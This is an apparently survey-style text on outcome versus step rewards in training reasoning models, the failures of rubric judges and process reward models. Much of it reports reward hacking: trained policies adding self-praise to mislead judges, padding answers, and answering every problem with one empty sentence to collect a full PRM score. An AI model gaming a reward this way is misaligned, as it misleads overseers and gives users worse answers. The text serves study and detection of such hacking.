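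Knowing where the first error occurs matters most on hard problems. If 95% of solutions are wrong, learning that another one is wrong gives only 0.07 bits of information, while learning which of its 16 steps contains the first error can give up to 4 bits.

### Why the results differ

Lightman and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict to the amount of step feedback. In their small experiment, a little process supervision worked about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better with more data. This fits the earlier study, where the PRM learned from 1,560 labelled solutions and the ORM from 96 attempts at each of about 7,000 problems. But the earlier PRM started from the ORM's weights, so it benefited from the outcome data too.

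The benefit of step feedback probably also depends on how difficult the problems are. In the ProcessBench annotations, solutions with correct final answers contained bad reasoning much less often on GSM8K than on MATH. Checking the answer is therefore a good substitute for checking the steps on GSM8K, so a PRM adds less there.

Uesato and colleagues found the clearest advantage of process feedback in the quality of the reasoning, while Lightman and colleagues found it in the number of right answers and didn't measure trace error. Lightman and colleagues also kept the policy fixed, so their result shows that a PRM is better at choosing among solutions, but not that rewarding steps trains a better policy.

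### Large-scale training on checkable answers

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a well-known large reasoning model from early 2025, with rule-based rewards alone and did not reward individual reasoning steps. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Voting over several attempts raised the share to 86.7%. The model also learned to check its work and try other approaches, though it was not specifically rewarded for either.

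The team had chosen not to reward particular ways of reasoning because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. The cost of grading was another consideration, since training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million rollouts. A program can check that many final answers with little compute, while the human labels in PRM800K cover 75,000 solutions.

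DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, lists its reasons for abandoning them:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A learned process reward leads to reward hacking, and retraining the reward model complicates the whole system.

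The first two problems are easy to see in long chains of thought. A policy may try an approach, find that it fails and go back. A PRM trained on correctness would mark the failed attempt as an error, even if it helped the policy find the solution.

DeepSeek still used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety in training the final R1 model, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second reinforcement learning stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. It also applied one rule-based reward to the reasoning itself, based on the share of words in the intended language. This reward made the chain of thought easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

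R1 showed that outcome rewards are enough to train a strong reasoning model when a program can check the answers. DeepSeek published no comparison with a PRM at the same scale, so this result doesn't establish that outcome rewards are better than step rewards.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a more recent open recipe for training a language model after pretraining, also relies on outcomes, even for a task where a PRM might seem more useful. In its stage for research agents, which may call tools up to 100 times per question, an LLM judge compares the final answer with the known one and gives a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for incomplete lists. The only condition on the process is that the agent must make at least two successful tool calls to get any reward, which discourages it from answering from memory. An agent can still make two pointless calls and give a memorised answer, so the developers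 read rollouts to check for this. One recipe is little evidence of practice elsewhere, but it shows that developers can choose an outcome reward even when it is noisy and each rollout takes a lot of compute.

### How much does a learner lose without step labels?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that outcome supervision can be almost as informative as process supervision. In their setting, a learner has a fixed set of recorded rollouts and sees either the reward for every step or only the total for each rollout.

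Their method finds the step rewards that best reproduce the totals, then passes them to any algorithm that needs step rewards. Suppose rollouts with steps a and b total 2, those with a and c total 1, and those with b and c total 1. Then a and b must be worth 1 each, and c must be worth 0. No one had to label a step, because the same steps appeared in different combinations.

The error in the estimated value of a policy is at most a constant times

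H^(3/2) × √(C · log(M/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of rollouts, M is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures how well the rollouts cover what the policy would do. Doubling the number of steps requires up to eight times as many rollouts for the same guarantee. That can be a lot of rollouts, but the number grows far more slowly than if it doubled with every added step. This slower growth is what "up to polynomial factors" means in the claim that outcome supervision is no harder.

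The theorem depends on three assumptions:

- The outcome is the sum of the step rewards.
- The true reward function is among the candidates.
- The recorded rollouts include the situations and steps that a good policy would produce, and include them often enough.

The theorem's third assumption requires coverage only of single steps, not of whole rollouts, and this is the main advance. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two options, and the recorded choices are random. Each right choice appears in half of the rollouts, but all 20 appear together in only about one in a million.

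This advantage is smaller for language models. A language model's "situation" is normally all the text so far, so the situation at the last step already identifies the whole rollout. The two kinds of coverage are therefore the same, unless the learner can treat different texts as the same situation. The equivalence between the two kinds of supervision still holds, but the guarantee may be weak for both.

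Jia and colleagues also considered developers who can check answers or sample continuations. They proved that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal PRM. For a text-writing policy, the advantage of a step is its progress, meaning how much it changes the chance of success. In the egg problem, progress sums to +0.125 over Solution A's steps and −0.875 over Solution B's. Each sum equals the outcome (1 for A, 0 for B) minus the initial success rate of 0.875. Rewarding progress therefore favours the same solutions as an answer check, but gives feedback at every step.

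Rewarding the chance of success itself lacks this property because a policy could collect more reward by adding filler once that chance is high. Jia and colleagues show that such rewards can lead to worse policies. But "optimal" here refers only to outcomes. A false line can make progress, as in Solution A, so even a perfect PRM of this kind would not remove trace errors.

A result from May 2026, however, seems to favor step labels. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) states that learning to verify n-step solutions takes about n / ln n times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels, which is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. The main assumption, which is plausible for language models, is that two models can give the same final answers equally often while reasoning differently. Without this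 assumption, Guo states, the two kinds of label are equally efficient up to a constant.

The two results would not conflict, because Jia and colleagues allow for polynomial factors and n / ln n grows more slowly than n. The problems also differ, since Jia and colleagues study how to learn a policy and Guo studies how to learn a verifier.

However, the ratio doesn't follow from the error bounds in Guo's theorem. With T training examples and a constant d for the complexity of the problem, these are

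process supervision: error ≤ d · n · ln(T/n) / T

outcome supervision: error ≥ d · n · ln(T) / T

The bounds differ only in their logarithms. If n is 20 and d · n divided by the target error is 10,000, they imply a ratio of about 1.4, not 6.7. The thesis also reports an experiment on MATH, where outcome supervision needed 4.8 times as many examples for solutions averaging 14 steps. This is useful evidence that step labels are more efficient, but one average length isn't enough to establish how the ratio grows with the number of steps.

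Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that the value of step labels depends on how the steps determine the outcome. If the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, the number of rollouts needed grows with H⁴ when learning from outcomes and H³ when learning from step labels, where H is the number of steps. If a rollout succeeds only when every step is right, the number needed to learn from outcomes can grow exponentially with H. In their worst case, no learner can be sure of coming close to the best policy with fewer than about 2^(H−2) rollouts, which is about 260,000 for 20 steps and 270 billion for 40.

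A combination lock illustrates the reason. Almost every recorded attempt fails, and a failure doesn't reveal which digits were right. If each digit were labeled right or wrong, a few attempts would be enough to find the combination. This does not contradict the equivalence theorem, which assumes that the outcome is a sum.

R1-Zero learned from outcomes alone, even though a mathematical proof resembles the lock in that one invalid step makes it invalid. Its base model already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems in one attempt, so successes were common enough to learn from, and R1-Zero kept generating new rollouts as it improved. The exponential bound applies to a learner that has only old rollouts and no useful knowledge of which steps are likely to be right.

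New rollouts do not always solve the problem, however. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that collect their own data. It shows that outcome rewards are enough under broad conditions, but it also gives a two-step problem where the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With step rewards, the attempts needed grow only with the square of the number of features, so the structure of the reward can matter more than the length of the task.

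### One reward for a long search

An AI agent may search the web or a database many times before it answers a question. If only the final answer earns a reward, GRPO gets no signal from a group of rollouts that all fail, even if some found half of the evidence. It also credits useless searches along with useful ones.

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), published in September, presents a method called FactAgent that derives step rewards from final outcomes. After a search, the agent can write the facts it has found into a store. Its prompt contains only the question, the store and the latest search result, so it loses anything it doesn't record. When a group of rollouts is finished, a program groups facts with the same meaning and estimates the usefulness of each:

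V = (S + 0.5) / (N + 1) − group success rate

N is the number of rollouts that recorded the fact, and S is the number of those that succeeded. Suppose four of eight rollouts succeed, and five of the eight, including all four successful ones, recorded that a certain king was born in Pagan. The first term is (4 + 0.5) / (5 + 1) = 0.75, and V is +0.25. The added constants keep a single lucky rollout from making a fact look certain to help.

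The program then adds up V for the distinct facts in the store and compresses the total to between −1 and 1. Each step's reward is the change in this number, so recording a fact again adds no reward. The search that found the fact gets 20% of the reward and the step that recorded it gets 80%. Training adds half of this reward to the usual advantage from the final answer.

The formula works poorly when every rollout fails, which is when step rewards would be most useful. In that case it favours rare facts, whether or not they help. A fact gets +0.25 if one of eight failed rollouts recorded it, but only +0.06 if all eight did. Even when only some rollouts fail, V measures a correlation, so a fact can score well just because successful rollouts often happen to include it.

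With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, FactAgent gave exactly the right answer to 51.2% of questions across seven datasets, compared with 40.5% without the step rewards. The difference was larger for questions that require several pieces of evidence (45.8% with step rewards and 31.4% without) than for simpler ones (55.5% and 47.5%).

That gap of almost 11 points probably overstates the value of step rewards. ReSearch, another agent trained on outcomes alone, scored 48.0%, but it used Google Search, while FactAgent searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Search-R1, also trained on outcomes, searched the same copy and scored 43.2%. FactAgent without step rewards did worse than both, perhaps because it never learned to use its store. Its record of relevant facts did not clearly improve during training, whereas with step rewards it improved by almost 40% in relative terms. Some of the gain may therefore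 come from solving a problem that the store created.

In October 2026, Huang, Hou and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same 14,000 questions with the same budget and changed only the reward. They built the questions from linked facts in Wikipedia, so a program had a list of the passages each answer required and could reward a search for finding a new one.

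| Reward | Average F1 on seven datasets |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 51.25 |
| Evidence found, added to the reward for the whole rollout | 52.64 |
| Evidence found, credited to the search that found it | 54.34 |

F1 here measures the word overlap between the given answer and the correct one. The same information about evidence helped more than twice as much when the algorithm credited it to the right search. On questions that require several pieces of evidence, the gain over feedback on the final answer alone was 4.81 points.

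The timing of the reward also mattered. One question asks for the dynasty of the father of Burma's king from 1171 to 1174. A search may find the king and the father's dynasty but not the passage that connects the two men. Huang and colleagues tested whether to reward the dynasty at once or only after the agent had found the missing link. With credit for individual searches, immediate rewards led to a higher score, 54.34 compared with 52.96. With one reward for the whole rollout, the two versions were almost equal.

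The trained agent found more evidence, but with the same amount of evidence, it was about equally good at answering. This suggests that the step rewards mainly taught it to search. These rewards also required questions with known supporting passages, which most real research tasks lack.

### When to use each kind of feedback

Uesato and colleagues proposed, as a general rule, using outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success is available, and process feedback otherwise. R1 fits this rule because a program could check its mathematics and code. The face-mask example fits too. If a student will read the working, the final answer is not a complete measure of success, so the reasoning needs its own feedback.

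In the PRM results on MATH, step feedback led to more correct answers even though the problems have checkable answers. This can be consistent with the rule, because a program can check an answer only if someone already knows the correct one, which is true of training problems but not of new problems that users submit. A developer can therefore follow the rule by training the policy on final answers and later using a PRM to select among its solutions.

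Search agents are an exception. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the final answer was a reliable measure, but adding rewards for evidence still helped. A reliable and complete measure can still be too sparse to learn from efficiently. Before adding step rewards, a developer could check how often all the rollouts in a group get the same outcome. If most groups contain both successes and failures, the outcome already provides a usable signal.

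The rule also depends on good process feedback being available. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design. A program can measure the power consumption and area of a finished layout, but grading each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. DeepSeek had a similar problem with general reasoning, where it was unclear even what counted as a step.

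## How do rubric judges fail when a model is trained against them?

A rubric judge can grade work that has no checkable answer or steps, but its score can be wrong if the judge misapplies a criterion or the rubric omits something important. Even small faults can cause problems in training, because the policy learns to write more of whatever gets undeserved credit.

### When the judge misapplies a criterion

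In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions with one judge, then regraded the answers with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and all three stronger judges rejected it. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied or left out. In the rest, it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

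For instance, a judge may pass an answer that gives only the dose of a drug when the criterion also requires the maximum length of treatment. The grading prompt already included an instruction to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part, so instructions alone don't prevent this error. Splitting such criteria into single requirements should help more, but the judge then has to give more verdicts.

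A stronger judge makes fewer of these errors. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the three judges on 83% of medical and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. When used as the training judge, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B did, but the two judges made each kind of error in nearly the same proportions.

Judges also react to features unrelated to the criteria. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had two older judges and five from 2026 compare pairs of answers. They changed one feature of a pair at a time and counted how many verdicts changed, beyond those that changed when they gave a judge the same prompt twice. Broken reasoning should change the verdict, so there they counted the flaws that the judge missed.

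| Test (failures per 100 verdicts) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the opposite order | 37 | 21 | 1–6 |
| Padding added to the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0–3 |
| Padding added to the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 |
| One answer rewritten in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29–38 |
| Broken reasoning in the better answer | 35 | 1 | 2–10 |

Judges' preference for answers in one position has almost disappeared. It can't arise when a judge scores each answer alone, as most rubric judges do in training. In pairwise comparison, a developer can remove it by running the judge on both orders and averaging the results, which doubles the number of judge calls.

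Judges' preference for longer answers has partly reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while the 2026 judges penalised it so strongly that their median accuracy fell from 97% to 85% when the better answer was padded. But these judges may not be typical of the ones developers use. *Judging the Judges*, an April 2026 paper on reducing judge bias, found that most of the models it tested still favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones.

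Tone had the largest effect. When the better answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the 2026 judges' median accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. This drop probably overstates the bias. The two answers in each pair were equally correct and differed mainly in clarity, and the rewrite may have made the better one less clear.

Judges can also favour their own outputs, even on objective criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, turned 5,685 software tests into yes/no criteria and asked judges whether a piece of code would pass each one. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass code that had failed a test if it had written the code itself. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8. GPT-5's verdicts matched the test results 97% of the time, so its ratio compares small error rates. On HealthBench, where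 criteria are more subjective, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points.

This bias matters most when a developer trains a model on its own verdicts or those of a closely related model. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Pombal and colleagues also found that criteria on which judges often disagree are more prone to it, so a developer could remove or rewrite those criteria.

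Some policies learn to praise their own answers. Mahmoud and colleagues cite an earlier project on instruction following in which models wrote long self-evaluations that misled the judge. The developers added criteria that penalise such text. This works for habits a developer already knows about, but a policy may find other ways to mislead the judge.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A policy can also get a high score for a poor answer even when the judge applies every criterion correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a medical policy, trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, with the same model before training. The three stronger judges preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they were not.

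On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges without a rubric rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Their rating for overall quality fell by 1.02.

One possible reason is that rubrics mostly reward answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while those for being correct or avoiding unwanted content carried only 8.6%. It is much easier to list the facts a good answer should mention than to list every way an answer could mislead. During training, the policy's success on criteria for containing something rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on criteria for correctness or avoidance fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers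 became longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

These are correlations, and judges without a rubric have biases too. If they penalize padding as much as the judges Lukassen and colleagues tested, they may have scored long answers too low. But the increase in false claims suggests that the policy's answers did get worse in at least one respect.

A test with a similar rubric can miss this failure. In the same training run, the policy's HealthBench score kept improving until the end. HealthBench was independent of the training rubrics, but 76% of its weight is also on criteria that reward an answer for including something.

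Adding penalties for errors and irrelevant material would address the imbalance. But Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on negative criteria, such as these penalties, than on positive ones. Another option is to revise the rubric during training as new faults appear. Shan and Shao warn that when the rubric and the policy change together, they can reinforce each other's errors, and the criteria can drift from their original purpose.

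### How training enlarges a small fault

In June 2026, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, described a judge's score as a sum:

J = Q + B + ε

A judge's score can be written as Q + B + ε, where Q is the true quality of the answer, B is the effect of the judge's biases, and ε is random noise. Noise tends to average out over many rollouts, but a bias pushes training in the same direction every time. Reward hacking occurs when the average of B rises while the average of Q stays flat or falls. B would also include the effect of an omission in the rubric, because an omission also makes the score differ from true quality.

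For an invented example, suppose a policy writes two kinds of answer. Plain answers have a true quality of 0.60 and get a score of 0.60. Others spend a few sentences praising themselves, which leaves less room for content, so their true quality is 0.50. The judge adds 0.30 for the praise and gives them 0.80. The averages then depend on how often the policy praises itself:

| Share of self-praising answers | Average score | Average true quality |
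|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.51 |

The judge's average error grows from 0.03 to 0.27 because the policy changes while the judge's rule stays the same. GRPO makes this happen quickly. If one of ten rollouts contains self-praise, it gets an advantage of +3, the same as a single correct answer among ten. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantage would be just as large if the judge added only 0.11 for self-praise, as long as the rollouts' scores were otherwise equal.

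In real training, nobody knows Q, and many biases act at once. Wang and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, an environment that adds one known bias to an ordinary judge. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B grades the answer against the rubric. Another checks whether the answer has a certain feature, and if it does, the policy gets a bonus of 0.5. The policy trains on the total, called the *proxy score*, while the researchers also track the *clean score*, which excludes the bonus.

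They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. On each dataset, they tested four bonuses: for specific words, phrases that bless the reader, self-praise and a particular output format. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, where the proxy score kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell. The policy did not learn to exploit the blessing bonus on VerInstruct or the format bonus on HealthBench, perhaps because it rarely produced those features by chance.

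The team dated the start of hacking to the first training step at which both the gap between the scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the rewarded feature had passed their thresholds. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (step) | Detector's estimate (step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
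| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with success in the first 60 steps. If 20% of successful answers and 32% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.20/0.80) / (0.32/0.68), or 0.53. Within each dataset, hacking started earlier for features with higher ratios, probably because training on the real task reinforces features that accompany good answers, so the policy produces them and receives the bonus more often.

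Once hacking started, the feature became at least 40% more common within 100 steps in every run except the format run. Even when asked, Qwen3-4B produced that format only 66% of the time, compared with 95–100% for the other features.

Hacking also did lasting damage to the policy's HealthBench score, which rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training with the clean judge but fell to 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. However, on Arena-Hard, where another language model compares answers, the policy that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 after clean training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the habits learned in training also earn higher scores from the model that grades Arena-Hard.

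A bonus of 0.5 is large, since the team counted any answer with a clean score above 0.5 as a success. However, features with lower odds ratios still took longer to emerge when the bonus was 0.3 or 1.0. The clean score also only approximates true quality, because the judge that produces it has its own biases.

### Detecting it and slowing it down

Wang and colleagues also built a detector, an AI agent that reads the training log. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and proxy scores, but not the clean scores or the bonus. The agent compares answers from early and late in training, guesses which habit is becoming more common, measures how often that habit appears, and narrows down when its frequency began to rise sharply.

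The best version of the detector found hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of when hacking began was off by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the format run, where hacking developed slowly and its start was hard to define. General coding agents also found hacking in every run but were less accurate about when it began. Simpler monitors that examined each training step separately missed hacking in three of the six runs. Every run in the comparison contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one added bias. The detector doesn't repair the reward.

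Reward hacking occurs even without added bias. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policy on a hard subset of HealthBench. Both scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2% and began to decline, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell almost 22 points from its peak.

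If a judge were too lenient by a constant amount, the two curves would stay the same distance apart. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the curves could also separate if Claude undervalued a style that became more common during training. But late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit, which suggests that the answers did get worse.

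Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the same process criterion by criterion. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and measured the share, by weight, that all three stronger judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Some of the rise may have occurred because real improvements became rarer, so random changes in verdicts made up more of the new credits. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards.

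A stronger judge therefore works well against misapplied criteria, but it costs more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

Yang and colleagues propose *rubric dropout*, which doesn't require a better judge. At each training step, a program randomly ignores 30–50% of a prompt's criteria. It ignores the same criteria for every rollout of that prompt, so their scores remain comparable. A habit that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well organised", then earns a reward only some of the time.

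If two criteria check for the same thing and the program drops each independently with a probability of 50%, it removes both only 25% of the time. A second version of the method therefore drops similar criteria together, and it gave better results. Giving more weight to criteria that separate the rollouts did worse than the ordinary rubric. Yang and colleagues suggest that the policy may be learning to exploit those criteria. If so, Rubric Response Theory could face the same risk, since it also gives such criteria more influence.

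With half the criteria dropped, Claude's average score late in training was 30.1% on medical questions and 57.4% on science questions, compared with 28.2% and 50.4% without dropout. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The science run without dropout had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping there would have been better than continuing with dropout.

Finding that point without an expensive judge is difficult, because the training judge's score keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure based on the policy's own probabilities. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program then calculates how likely the policy would be to write the same answers without it:

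gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

Per-token averages of −0.8 and −0.5, for example, give a gap of −0.3. The closer the gap is to zero, the more the policy already writes as it would if it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the three stronger judges' score. Those judges used the same rubric, though, so the measure can be used to detect when a policy stops improving on the criteria, but not to find what the criteria leave out.

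### How much depends on the judge

In *Judging the Judges* (unrelated to the April paper of that name), Liu, Harrington and colleagues (October 2026) kept the rubrics fixed and changed only the judge. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the RaR-Medicine rubrics with each of five judges, then with pairs of judges. They call their method for combining judges RaRE.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
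|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average without disputed rollouts | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, without disputed rollouts (RaRE) | 0.364 |

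The choice of judge made a difference of 4.3 percentage points, about as much as the untrained model gained from training with the weakest judge. GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, but the rankings were similar when GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, regraded the answers.

The judges also affected answer length very differently. Before training, 4% of answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters. After training, the share was 16% with Gemini as the judge, 43% with GPT-4o-mini, 76% with DeepSeek and 97% with GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B was the accurate judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, so judging the criteria accurately evidently doesn't keep answers short. A length penalty cut the share with GPT-4o-mini to 0.2% without lowering the HealthBench score.

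The unweighted average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores did worse than DeepSeek's scores alone because it gave the weaker judge equal influence. Averaging also hides disagreement. If one judge gives a rollout 5 out of 5 and the other gives it 1, the average is 3, which matches neither judge's assessment.

RaRE's first change is to weight each judge by its confidence. Like G-Eval, it calculates an expected mark E from a judge's probabilities for the marks from 1 to 5, but it also calculates their variance, Var. The reward is then

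reward = (1/5) × Σ c_j E_j / Σ c_j, where c_j = 1 / (1 + Var_j)

Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a mark of 5, and the other splits its probability evenly between 1 and 3. The first has a weight of 1. The second has an expected mark of 2 and a variance of 1, so its weight is 0.5. The combined mark is (1 × 5 + 0.5 × 2) / 1.5 = 4, compared with 3.5 for the plain average, and the reward is 0.8.

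The second change is to ignore rollouts on which the judges' scores differ too much. On medical questions, the limit was 1.2 marks, so RaRE would ignore the rollout in this example. It replaces the reward with the average reward of the other rollouts in the group, which makes the advantage zero, so the policy learns nothing from the rollout. With Gemini and DeepSeek, this affected about 5% of rollouts but raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347. Confidence weighting alone did slightly worse than using either judge by itself. Together, the two changes gave the best result, 2.5 points above the best single judge.

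That gain is less certain than it looks because Liu and colleagues chose the limit using a subset of HealthBench, the same test they used for the final comparison. Results on that subset were also erratic. Ignoring no rollouts gave 0.314, ignoring 2% gave 0.273, and ignoring 5% gave 0.330. If each figure comes from a single training run, as seems likely, chance could explain some of these differences. On GPQA-Diamond, where the team trained each policy five times, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, which is not a significant difference.

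Combining judges also can't correct errors that they share. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, when a misleading feature changed one 2026 judge's verdict, it changed another's 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict stayed the same. Disagreement between judges can be informative. If only one judge notices that an answer is dangerous, RaRE may exclude that answer from training, so the policy gets no penalty for it.

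## How do process reward models fail?

A process reward model (PRM) learns what to reward from labelled steps, so it avoids the errors a rubric-based judge can make in applying written criteria, but it can learn to reward features other than correctness that predict the labels. Because the PRM scores every step, training a policy on its scores creates many opportunities to reinforce features that raise the reward without making the reasoning more correct.

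### What a step score responds to

In *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) hid parts of solutions to test which ones affect a step scorer's scores. They split each step into a thought, which describes in words what to do next, and a calculation. In the egg problem, a thought might be "find the total number of eggs" and its calculation "3 × 12 = 36". They trained the scorers on pairs of steps, one of which had led to the right answer much more often than the other. To solve test problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct then wrote five candidates for each step, and a program kept the highest-scoring one.

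| What the scorer sees | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No scorer, one attempt | 78.5% | 31.2% |
| All thoughts and calculations | 86.2% | 38.6% |
| All calculations, no thoughts | 85.8% | 39.6% |
| Newest calculation only | 82.1% | 37.5% |
| Everything so far and the next thought, without its calculation | 79.4% | 31.0% |

Removing the thoughts from the scorer's input made no significant difference. Removing the earlier calculations reduced accuracy, so the scorer was using some context. But with only the newest calculation, the scorer still gave half of the improvement on GSM8K and three-quarters of it on MATH. A scorer that judged a plan before seeing the calculation hardly helped, although a version built on Qwen2-7B improved GSM8K accuracy by 3.3 points.

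These scorers apparently relied on the equations and had trouble telling a good plan from a bad one. Judging a plan is also harder, because the calculation that follows can still go wrong. The experiment used the scorers only to choose between steps, so it doesn't show what a policy would learn from them.

PRMs also often give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong, according to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026). The paper attributes this partly to the training data, in which correct steps outnumber incorrect ones because even a failed solution usually starts with several correct steps.

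In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench and measured how much the scores of two open PRMs changed. Some edits changed only the style. Others broke the logic, for example by changing the numbers in the question but not in the solution, or by adding an assumption the problem doesn't support. The table gives the average change on a scale from 0 to 1.

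| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unsupported assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question replaced by an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs were rightly insensitive to changes of style, but they missed different kinds of broken logic. Skywork barely penalised unsupported assumptions. Qwen gave solutions almost the same score when there was no question. Tiwari and colleagues report that Qwen also usually failed to detect that a question was unrelated to the solution, whereas Skywork's score most often fell by about 0.8. However, their averages show the opposite, so this last difference is uncertain.

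The paper concludes that current PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. This seems too strong, because Qwen's score fell sharply when the numbers changed. A more cautious reading is that each PRM detects some types of errors but often misses others.

### Training a policy on PRM scores alone

Blind spots matter more once a policy can learn to exploit them. Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, using PRM scores as the only reward. One run used the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, so the reward was its score for the last step. The other used the Qwen PRM, which looks for the first wrong step, so the reward was the lowest step score.

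*Reward Under Attack* reports in its abstract rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. With Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

The policy learned opposite habits from the two PRMs. With Skywork, it wrote elaborate reasoning that looked like progress but was flawed. With Qwen, it answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so a PRM that only checks for mistakes has no basis for giving it a lower score.

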